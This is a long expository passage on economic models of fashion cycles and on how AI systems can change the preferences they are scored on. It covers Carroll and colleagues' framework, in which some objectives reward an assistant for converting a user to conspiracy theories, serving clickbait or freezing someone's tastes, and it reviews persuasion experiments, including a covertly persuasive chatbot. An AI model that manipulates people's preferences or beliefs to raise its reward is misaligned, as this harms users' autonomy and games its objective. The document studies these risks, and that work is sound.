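The new café attracts customers only while natives are better informed than tourists. If N_A is the share of natives who know about it, N_B the share of tourists who do, and n the share of the whole population that goes there, then

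n(1 − n) = k(N_A − N_B)

where k is a constant that is smaller when the new café costs more. The gap between N_A and N_B is small at the start, widens as the natives hear the news, and closes as the tourists catch up. The café's popularity rises and falls with it. By the end everybody knows the address and nobody has a reason to pay extra to go there, so the natives are ready for another café. Nobody's preferences have changed, only what people know.

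Matsuyama's cycle occurs only when people meet the other type unusually often, and this one only when they meet their own type unusually often. Matsuyama's model therefore suits fashions in things anyone in the street can see, such as a colour, while this one suits fashions in things they can't, such as the location of a good café.

### A designer who sells status

*Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer, 1993) adds a seller. In its model, people are either high or low types, where "high" might mean wealthy, well educated or good company. Everyone wants a high-type partner, but nobody can see anyone else's type. A single designer sells a design that is useful only because its owners get paired with each other.

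The designer begins with a high price that only high types will pay, so owning the design shows that someone is a high type. Because the design lasts and extra copies cost nothing to make, the designer lowers the price over time to reach more buyers. Each new group of buyers makes the design a weaker sign that its owner is a high type. Once enough people own it, the designer can make more money by launching a new design at a high price, and the process starts again.

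In the version he published in 1995, Pesendorfer gives conditions under which all consumers would be better off if fashion were banned. A single period is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose that 40 per cent of people are high types, and that getting a high-type partner instead of a low-type one is worth 100 to a high type and 50 to a low type. (These numbers are invented, but the pairing rule is the one that Coelho and colleagues describe.)

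| | Each high type gets | Each low type gets |
|---|---|---|
| No fashion, random partners | 40 | 20 |
| All high types buy a design for 55 | 45 | 0 |
| All high types buy a design for 90 | 10 | 0 |

At a price of 90, every consumer would gain from a ban. High types buy anyway because, once the design exists, anyone without it is paired with a low type. In general, if α is the share of high types and v is what a high-type partner is worth to a high type, high types gain from a ban when the price is above (1 − α)v, which is 60 here. Low types gain from a ban at either price. In the full model the price falls over the life of a design, so the comparison has to cover that whole period, not just the launch.

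A ban would still lose the gain from putting high types together. Doing so produces 40 per person across the whole population, compared with 28 from random pairing, because high types value each other's company more than low types do. In the last row of the table, the designer collects much more than this gain. Temzelides's *Fashion Statement* focuses on the gain and shows that a fashion with no use in itself can improve matching when people know things about themselves that others can't see. Other people imitate whatever works, so the fashion has to keep changing to stay useful.

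Pesendorfer finds equilibria with competing designers in which fashions change less often and prices stay above the monopolist's. So although competition normally lowers prices, it may not be a better remedy than a ban.

Coelho and colleagues reject Pesendorfer's model as unrealistic. They object that clothes in the model neither keep anyone warm nor look attractive, and that people cannot choose their own partners. In the model, a high type is happier when more high types wear the same design, but a real party guest is usually embarrassed to see someone else in her dress. They also point out that Pesendorfer quotes Simmel but omits the words about a desire for change without marking the omission.

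In his *Response to “Fashion Cycles in Economics”*, Pesendorfer restates the argument that a fashion good is a signal that loses its value as its price falls. In his *Second Reply to Coelho, Klein, and McClure*, he accuses the critics of attacking harmless simplifications without asking whether the results depend on them. That is a reasonable question to ask, and some of the criticisms do target simplifications that don't affect the results. For example, if all designs were equally warm, warmth would give nobody a reason to prefer the latest one.

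A more serious problem is that people in the model see only what others are wearing now. If they could remember who wore a design when it was expensive, the early buyers would still stand out after its price fell and would have less reason to pay for the next design. The model therefore suits strangers better than people who have known each other for years.

### When the preference itself spreads

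In the models so far, people have lasting reasons for their preferences. The model in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) assumes only that people copy each other's preferences as well as each other's behaviour. It includes no wish to stand apart and no fixed social classes.

A person may or may not wear red shoes, and may or may not like them, which gives four combinations. When two people meet, one may copy whether the other wears the shoes, whether the other likes them, both or neither. Copying can therefore also mean giving up the shoes or no longer liking them. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of copying is usually 0.1. It rises to 0.3 when someone who likes the shoes meets someone who wears them, because liking something makes a person more open to people who have it. The exception is when both people like and wear the shoes, since they have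 nothing to copy from each other. Someone who wears the shoes without liking them has a 0.15 chance of copying a person who neither wears nor likes them.

Suppose a woman who wears and likes red shoes meets one who wears them but doesn't care about them. The first has a 0.3 chance of copying the second's indifference, while the second has only a 0.1 chance of copying the first's liking. People who like red shoes lose their enthusiasm because liking the shoes makes them pay attention to everyone who wears them, including people who don't care about them.

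Write g for the share of people who like the shoes, x for the share who wear them without liking them, w for the higher chance of copying (0.3) and u for the usual one (0.1). Then the rate at which g changes is

−(w − u) g x

This is never positive, so in this simple version liking can only decline. The number of people wearing the shoes can still grow for a while if enough people like them at the start. With the numbers above, about 17 per cent of the population has to like the shoes before they can spread from a small number of wearers. The initial number of wearers doesn't affect whether the shoes spread, so giving them away would not help a style that too few people liked.

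Acerbi and co-authors divide the cycle into four phases. A liking for a behaviour spreads through the population, and then the behaviour spreads among those who like it. Next, indifferent wearers become common and the liking disappears. Finally, the behaviour disappears because nobody is keen to copy it any more.

To explain where likings come from, researchers simulated 100 people with many traits. Each person can like or dislike each trait to any degree, and more readily copies people whose traits she likes more overall. A liking spreads when someone whom others copy a lot happens to have it. The most influential people have traits that others like, but they don't much like widespread traits themselves, so they rarely copy anyone. They resemble Simmel's upper class, although nobody in the simulation starts with a rank or wants to be different.

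In these simulations, liking for a trait rises and falls before its popularity does, by about a fifth of the trait's lifetime on average. When red shoes are most common, liking for them has usually been falling for some time. Occasionally a trait stays common although people no longer much like it, because influential people happen to have it. Acerbi and colleagues suggest the name George as a real example, kept in use by its association with people like George Washington and George Clooney.

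### How the models compare with real fashions

Acerbi and colleagues compared their simulation with two other models. In one, people copy each other at random. In the other, people copy those of higher status and drop whatever they share with people of equal or lower status. The researchers wanted to reproduce two patterns seen in real fashions. A few names or dog breeds become very common while most stay rare, and the ones that gain popularity quickly also tend to lose it quickly.

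| | A few very popular traits, many rare ones | Correlation between speed of rise and speed of fall |
|---|---|---|
| American first names | Yes | 0.82 |
| Dog breeds | Yes | 0.53 |
| Simulation: copying preferences | Yes | 0.50 |
| Simulation: status | No | 0.58 |
| Simulation: random copying | Yes | −0.07 |

Only the preference simulation reproduces both patterns. The status simulation fails on the first pattern because high-status people abandon anything that becomes common, so nothing can stay popular as long as the name Mary or the standard tie knot has. This is decent evidence against a crude status model, but much weaker evidence against Pesendorfer's model, which includes a designer and prices. Acerbi and colleagues accept that a more elaborate status model might do better. Their most distinctive result, that liking rises and falls before popularity does, comes only from the simulation.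 Records of names and breeds can't confirm it because they show what parents and dog owners chose, not how much they liked it.

Simple versions of Simmel's account also have trouble explaining fashions that do not start at the top. Bellezza and Berger (2020), in *Trickle Round Signals*, point to expensive restaurants that serve macaroni and cheese and to high-status people who wear ripped jeans. They still explain this as signalling. A rich woman in ripped jeans is unlikely to seem poor, but someone whose status is slightly less secure might avoid them for fear of seeming so. If so, people can use clothes to set themselves apart even when the style started among people of lower status.

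The models do worst at explaining why old styles come back. Styles of women's clothing have returned about every twenty years (see the first section). In Pesendorfer's model each design gives way to a new one, and in the café model the natives move on to a new café, so neither model gives a reason for the old one to return. Matsuyama's colours return because there are only two of them, so people who leave blue can only switch to the other. In the preference simulations, traits sometimes revive by chance or because influential people adopt them again, but not at regular intervals.

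Matsuyama's model implies a length for the cycle. If people reconsider their colour once a year on average, the cycle takes about eleven months when θ is 0.6 and β is 0.8. It slows down as θ gets closer to β, and at θ = 0.79 it takes nearly seven years. Some values would give a twenty-year cycle, but the model doesn't explain why those values would hold.

### Fixed motives and moving tastes

The models differ most in how far down the change goes.

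| Model | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Matsuyama | Each person's wish to match or to differ | The colour that satisfies it |
| Karni and Schmeidler | What people want from a product's other users | The product they choose |
| Corneo and Jeanne | The wish to be among natives | Who knows where the natives go |
| Pesendorfer | The wish for a high-type partner | The design that identifies one |
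| Acerbi and colleagues | The way people copy each other | The liking, and then the behaviour |

In every row but the last, a person has a motive that never changes, and fashion changes only the object that serves it. Someone who knew that motive and what other people were about to do could advise her throughout the cycle. The last row has no such motive. A person who stops liking red shoes is not looking for something else to serve the same purpose.

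This also affects whether the models break von Weizsäcker's condition of adaptiveness, under which someone who switches to an option she prefers still prefers it once she is used to it. His two theorems concern a person's own consumption, and by that standard Matsuyama's nonconformists satisfy the condition. One woman's switch from blue to red barely changes the crowd, so she still prefers red afterwards. She goes back to blue later only because other people have moved. The same is true of the café customers and of Pesendorfer's buyers, whose basic wishes never change.

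The answer is different if other people's consumption can shape a person's taste, as von Weizsäcker allows when he treats imitation as a form of adaptation. Conformists then fit his theory well, because they like a colour more as it spreads. Nonconformists violate the condition, because they prefer red only until it becomes common, and Pesendorfer's high types violate it when low types start buying their design. Acerbi and colleagues' population also violates it, although nobody in it wants to be different. Liking for the shoes fades faster as more people wear them without caring about them.

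One person's purchases are not enough to tell which of these descriptions fits her. The coat buyer from the first section, who alternates between wide and narrow cuts, might be a conformist following the crowd or a nonconformist avoiding it, and in both cases she has always wanted the same thing. She might also have picked up a liking for wide coats from her friends and then lost it, in which case she has no steadier preference for an assistant to find. Data on what everyone around her was wearing would help distinguish the conformist from the nonconformist, but it would help much less in showing whether she had a lasting motive at all, because copied likings also rise and fall with what other people do.

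## When an AI can change the preferences it serves

A crowd can change what a person wants without anyone planning it. An AI assistant can too, but it has an objective. If its designers score it on the person's satisfaction, it may score highest by making her easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework that shows when this happens and how it depends on the alignment target.

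### Rewards that can change

The framework extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, with a reward of one point for each parcel it delivers. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

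In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the rewards are a person's evaluations, which can change, unlike the robot's points system. Carroll and co-authors write θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R(s, a; θ). The AI's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state.

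One action can therefore have several ratings, and the framework doesn't specify which one counts. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Designers then have to choose an objective, a rule that turns the ratings into one score.

The framework defines influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person could go through under that policy. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective contains an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences her. This definition doesn't require intent, so an objective that rewarded random behaviour would contain such an incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

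### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or stays one. If it does nothing, he is his normal self by the next step.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by Bob's normal self | 10 | −100 |
| Rated by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

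In his normal state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops being one. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designers score the system by adding up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Doing nothing gets 10 every time. Showing him conspiracy theories gets -100 at the first step, when his normal self does the rating, and 100 at each later step, when he has been converted and approves. The total for influencing him is 0 after two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing, but 100 after three steps, compared with 30. A system that maximizes the total over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

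Most people would object to that. But Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has energy, she rates nudges at 100 and wishes the trainer would always give them. Many people would want the AI to nudge her, although others would say it should leave her alone while she is tired. If the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no objective that uses only the numbers can get both cases right.

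One reply is that the numbers leave out important facts, such as that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and co-authors accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant. Kanwal and Tran fill part of the gap by modelling a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. They require that the system not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences. This would stop the system from converting Bob but allow the trainer to nudge Diana, provided it told her nothing untrue. It doesn't help with a taste for jazz or wide coats, which may not involve any false belief.

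### Seven ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One allows only policies that the person, in every reachable cognitive state, would rate at least as highly as inaction. The other seven score the AI as follows, where Σ is a sum over all steps and every score is an expected value.

| Objective | Score to maximise | What the system does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ) | Converts him if the horizon is three or more |
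| Final | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H) | Converts him whatever the horizon |
| Initial | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀) | Leaves his normal self alone, but keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Natural-shifts | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ), averaged over the θ he would have had at step t under inaction | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ), using only policies that preserve the natural reward evolution | Leaves him alone |
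| Myopic | R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ) for the current step only | Leaves his normal self alone, but keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Privileged | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ*), for one chosen θ* | Depends on the choice of θ* |

Maximising real-time reward can select something that a person opposes in every state she could be in, even though the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period come close to this objective. In one of the paper's examples, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in her present state. Influence moves her to a second state, where she would rate inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, yet three steps of inaction total 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25, or 45, because she rates everything higher in the second state.

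A defender of real-time reward could say that she is happier in the second state. The ratings can't establish that, just as they couldn't for the solicitor's two outlooks. The defence also requires honest ratings. If Bob knew how the system worked, his normal self could protect him by rating conspiracy theories at −10,000, and his other self could respond by rating them at 20,000.

Final reward scores outcomes by the preferences a person ends up with, on the theory that people judge better once they have seen how things turn out. It also gives the AI the most freedom to change those preferences. Even with a single step, converting Bob earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10, because his initial objection isn't counted. The paper compares this objective with standard RLHF, in which people rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a better rating by flattering or misleading them.

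### The poet who got what he wanted

Initial reward counts only a person's starting preferences, so a system can't improve its score merely by giving him new ones. But it may still change his preferences in the course of pursuing something he originally valued.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it, because it counts only the preferences he had before he tried it. By then, the assistant's own influence has led him to lose those preferences.

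Final reward produces an even odder plan. The assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns in time for him to rate the whole period, and he rates his years as a poet highly.

Another of the paper's examples shows how a system can get someone to meet his original goal by giving him a higher one. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. If an assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. That fully meets his original goal, but he still falls short of his new one and now worries about it.

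Initial reward can also lead to lock-in. If the designers measure Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Measuring his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily help, because he would ask to stay as he was each time. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a slower version, in which an AI pursues the objective a person gave it while gradually reducing her ability to revise that objective.

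The natural-shifts objective is meant to prevent lock-in by using the preferences the person would have had without the AI. Under it, the assistant still makes Derek a poet, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Under the constrained objective, the assistant leaves him alone, because it must not alter how his preferences would have evolved without it. But in most of the examples, this constraint allows the AI only to do nothing. It would also forbid most of what a tutor or therapy chatbot does, even though people use them hoping to change.

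Myopic reward depends only on the present step, so a system gains nothing by shaping future preferences. It can still influence people if doing so earns a high rating now. Standard RLHF also resembles this objective if each reply counts as one step, but it resembles final reward if each step is a word or part of a word, because the reader's opinion can change while she reads. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that ratings collected within one session reward agreement and reassurance even when these harm a person's longer-term interests.

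Privileged reward works if somebody can identify the right cognitive state to serve, such as that of a person with full information. But choosing that state means deciding which preferences should count, which is the original question. Privileged reward also doesn't necessarily prevent influence, because an assistant that privileges Derek's ambition still makes him a poet.

### How far ahead the system plans

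Researchers have disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A longer horizon gives the system more ways to influence people. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system trained over only nine cannot learn to do it. A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile when it lowers reward at first but raises it later, as in Bob's case. But it can also make influence less attractive, by including losses that come later.

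The paper's Theorem 1 concerns the second of these effects. It assumes that the person has two possible cognitive states, that chance plays no part, and that only a particular action by the AI can move her from her original state to the other one, with no way back. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the move than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the gain keeps growing. Bob's case lies outside the theorem because he recovers when the system stops, but similar arithmetic applies. Compared with inaction, converting him loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss.

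Whether a recommender shows clickbait can depend on how far ahead it plans. In one example, the system can show a user news or clickbait. She rates clickbait higher at first, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, and her later ratings fall. A system with a horizon of one considers only the next rating, so it shows clickbait. With a longer horizon, it shows news until the last step, when it switches to clickbait because later ratings no longer count. If it replans at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never shows clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Longer horizons might also let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, though this risk is hypothetical in the paper.

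Both effects can appear in one case. In another example, influencing a person takes two steps, each of which she rates at −10. Afterwards she rates the influence at 9, and her rating falls by 1 each step, while leaving her alone earns 1 per step. Influence scores worse than leaving her alone over horizons of up to 5 steps, better from 6 to 15, and worse again from 16. No general rule to plan further ahead, or less far, would suit every case.

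It may also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. It looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time. But its engineers keep retraining the prediction on what users did under the latest version, and each round makes the system's choices better at keeping users watching over the whole session. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process ends with the same policy as long-range planning.

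### Preferences that cycle by themselves

Theorem 1 doesn't cover preference cycles, because in a cycle tastes change on their own and later return. The objectives still apply, and an invented example shows how differently they treat a cycle. A listener's taste alternates each month between jazz and folk, and an app chooses her music. She rates a jazz playlist 10 in a jazz month and a folk playlist 8 in a folk month. In either month, she rates the other genre 2. These playlists don't affect her cycle. In a jazz month, the app can also play the same kind of jazz without a break. She rates this 9.5, because it is a little monotonous, and it keeps her taste on jazz for another month.

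Starting from a jazz month, the app plans for half a year.

| Objective | What the app does | Does it change her cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Holds her taste on jazz | Yes |
| Final | Plays jazz every month | No, but it would over five months |
| Initial | Plays jazz every month | Only if she can change the music herself |
| Natural-shifts | Follows her taste | No |
| Constrained real-time | Follows her taste | No |
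| Myopic | Follows her taste | No |
| Privileged, with the jazz taste chosen | Plays jazz every month | Only if she can change the music herself |

Under real-time reward, following her taste earns 54 over the six months. Holding it on jazz for five months and then letting go in the sixth earns 57.5. If her two tastes yield ratings of u and v, with u the higher, and holding her on the better-rated taste reduces the reward by c per month, then holding earns more in the long run when c is less than (u − v)/2. Here c is 0.5 and the limit is 1. A real-time system can therefore leave a cycle alone, but only when both phases are about equally easy to satisfy or holding her taste reduces the reward too much.

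Under final reward, the best choice depends on how many months the app runs. After six months her taste is back on jazz, so the app plays jazz throughout and scores 60 by her final standard. After five months she would want folk, and the app would score at most 40. It can score 49.5 instead by holding her taste on jazz for one month at the start, which shifts the cycle so that she ends on jazz.

Under initial reward, the app has no reason to hold her taste fixed if she has to listen to whatever it plays. It can play jazz through the folk months, when she rates jazz 2. If she can take over and put on folk, those months score badly by her initial taste. Playing jazz half the time then earns 36, while holding her taste fixed earns 57.5. The incentive for lock-in comes from her freedom to act on her new preference. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in a cooking game. A player who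 cares only about delivering plates would come to enjoy delivering onions if she tried it, so a robot that serves her initial preferences prevents her from trying.

The natural-shifts objective follows the cycle well as long as its timing is predictable. If her taste instead changes at random, and after a year she is equally likely to prefer either genre, the objective gives each taste a weight of one half from then on, whatever she currently wants. Jazz scores (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and folk scores (8 + 2)/2 = 5, so under a plan made at the start, the app would play jazz every month after the first year. Replanning each month from her current taste would avoid this for the next few months.

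### What counts as doing nothing

When preferences change on their own, "no influence" means letting them change as they would have without the AI. Keeping a taste fixed therefore counts as influence, and so does prolonging a jazz phase by one month, even though the listener still moves on to folk afterwards.

Kanwal and Tran think some influence on preferences is unavoidable and propose limiting its size and speed. The designer picks a baseline policy, and a formula measures how far the person's expected preferences under the AI are from those under the baseline at each step. One limit applies to the total distance over time and another to the distance at any one step.

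Cycles can make such distances overstate influence or miss it. Suppose a person's taste alternates between six months of jazz and six months of folk, and an app lengthens each twelve-month cycle by a month. After six cycles, she wants jazz when she would otherwise have wanted folk. The measured distance is then as large as it can be, although she has had the same tastes in the same order, only more slowly. Averaging can hide influence. If half of an app's users are on jazz and half on folk at any time, their average taste is always halfway between. An app that froze every user in her present taste would leave that average unchanged, so a measure based on expected preferences across all users would show no influence. The change would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares whole sequences of cognitive states.

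It can also be hard to say what counts as inaction, since a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing news as inaction because a system that ranked items by upvotes would show news by default, but it calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study recommenders on real platforms have compared them with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommender systems, and no platform at all. The measured influence of the same system can differ depending on the comparison.

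Fashion adds a further difficulty because the people a woman copies or avoids copying also have assistants. Switching off only hers does not show what she would have wanted in a world without assistants. The assistant's designer could compare her with a population in which nobody had one, but would have to guess what that population would wear.

The natural course isn't always worth protecting, either. Someone might give up smoking every January and start again every spring. A strict rule against influence would require her AI assistant to let her relapse each time. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path includes harm such as addiction. For education, they suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor. Someone then has to decide which cycles are harmful, since the mathematics doesn't determine that.

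### Other models of influence

Some recent work lets preferences change but assumes the AI can't change them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a game in which a person and an assistant act together over many rounds. The assistant sees what the person does but not what she prefers, and in each round both receive a reward based on her preferences in that round. Her preferences can drift or cycle, but their whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. Every policy therefore preserves the natural reward evolution, and optimizing real-time reward gives the assistant no incentive to influence her preferences. The paper's guarantees could cover a listener whose taste alternates by itself, but not one whose taste the app can keep from changing.

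An AI can also gain influence over what people do without changing what they want. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a person follows an AI's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. ε rises as she uses the system and falls when she stops. The paper gives the example of a driver who begins by checking the directions, finds that they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone, though her destination never changed. Under Carroll and co-authors' definition, this would not count as influence if her evaluations stayed the same, yet the AI now controls more of her journey. Under one further assumption, using influence today gives the AI in the model more of it later. Protecting the natural course of someone's preferences would not prevent this.

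Bob is unusually passive, and real users may resist. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to protect the preferences they started with. In the long run, the recommendation can stop having any direct effect on such a user's opinion. A user like this would be harder to influence, so the AI would need a longer horizon for influencing her to be worthwhile. But she has to notice the influence, and someone whose tastes normally come and go might not find it strange that one of them had stayed.

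*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) considers a population rather than one person. It formally models a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, reinforce those beliefs through what they write, and then learn from people again. The hypothesis is that a population in this loop will eventually converge on false beliefs. The paper uses "lock-in" for a set of ideas, values or beliefs that has become dominant and persistent, which is different from keeping one person's preferences fixed. If an app froze half its users on jazz and half on folk, every user's taste would be fixed, but neither taste would be dominant.

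## What has been measured of AI's influence on what people want

The previous section used hypothetical examples, in which the writer decides how easily an AI can change someone. Researchers have to test real people to learn how easily this happens, and most of their experiments measure something narrower than a preference.

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot about clothes. She might form a new belief, that wool outlasts polyester, or a new opinion, that the government should tax cheap imports. She might make a different choice and buy her next coat second-hand. Or she might start to like narrow coats more than wide ones, without learning anything new about either. Only this last change is clearly a change of preference. Her opinion about the tax is a kind of preference, since she would rather have the tax than not, but it could reverse if she changed her mind about what the tax would do.

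A change in behaviour can lead to a change in preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that behaviour often comes before the preference it seems to express. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. But an experiment that finds a change in what people choose has not yet shown that their preferences changed.

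### What one conversation can change

Chatbots can move beliefs in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Belief moved in the direction the AI argued, and later corrections reversed the increases. We would expect this if people wanted the truth throughout and the AI changed only what they believed was true.

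The strongest evidence on opinions comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

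This suggests that much of the change in opinion comes from changed beliefs. Someone who wants lower heating bills may start to support a policy because an AI tells her it will lower them, even though what she wants hasn't changed. The information need not be true, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. People in these experiments could rarely tell the difference. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they felt the partner had made things up.

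Choices can change without much change in opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, which people signed with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight persuasion strategies, giving people information about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The AI got these supporters to act on a preference they already held, so a system that inferred preferences from signatures would wrongly count this as new support.

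The debating study also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and an AI raised it by 21p. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither effect was detectable. A large, lasting increase in how much people cared about the charity should have affected the second donation, but a small one could have gone undetected. The effect on opinions also faded, but less completely. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9.

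### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, which is rarely true of the people campaigners try to reach. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared outside them.

A field experiment published eight days later supports him. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a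 yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments in which a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues. So the gap between 1 point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the open conversation more likely came from how much argument people heard than from their knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. The open conversation also came last, so its effect may have had less time to fade.

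Velez and co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is reassuring about hidden political argument but much less so about tastes, because a music app can play jazz without waiting for the subject to come up or making a case for it.

### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

The closest thing to a measured change in preference concerns AI itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to vary its warmth in even steps. Over four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

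At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. Yet at the end of the month, the intention to seek AI companionship was about 6 points stronger among those who had used the warm versions. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended, which grew over the month. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the AI's warmth made no detectable difference to people's intentions a month later. Using the warm versions for a month had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

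Psychologists call the two responses liking and wanting. They usually move together, but 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This makes it hard to apply von Weizsäcker's test of adaptive preferences, which asks whether someone still prefers an option once she is used to it. These participants' preference for the AI grew with use if it is measured by wanting, but shrank if it is measured by liking.

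We can't know from the trial whether the liking would eventually have reversed. The warm versions' lead would have disappeared after another eleven or twelve sessions if it had kept falling at the same rate, but the decline might equally have levelled off. Each person used only one version, so the lead is a difference between groups, and nobody chose between a warm AI and a cold one after getting used to both.

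### When the menu changes and when the taste does

Most experiments on recommender systems track what people click, play or buy. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which personalised suggestions led people to listen to more podcasts but a narrower range of them. Their tastes may have narrowed, or they may have played whatever was at the top of the screen.

When people's viewing changes, it is often hard to rule out that the recommender changed what it showed them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people's viewing changed after a campaign on the platform. The recommender appears to have used their responses to the campaign to adjust what it showed them. The share of celebrity content in their feeds rose most, by up to 1.7 per cent of its previous level, among people who had been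 seeing a moderate amount of it. A simple reminder or a habit would not easily explain that pattern. These users' viewing could therefore have changed without any change in their tastes.

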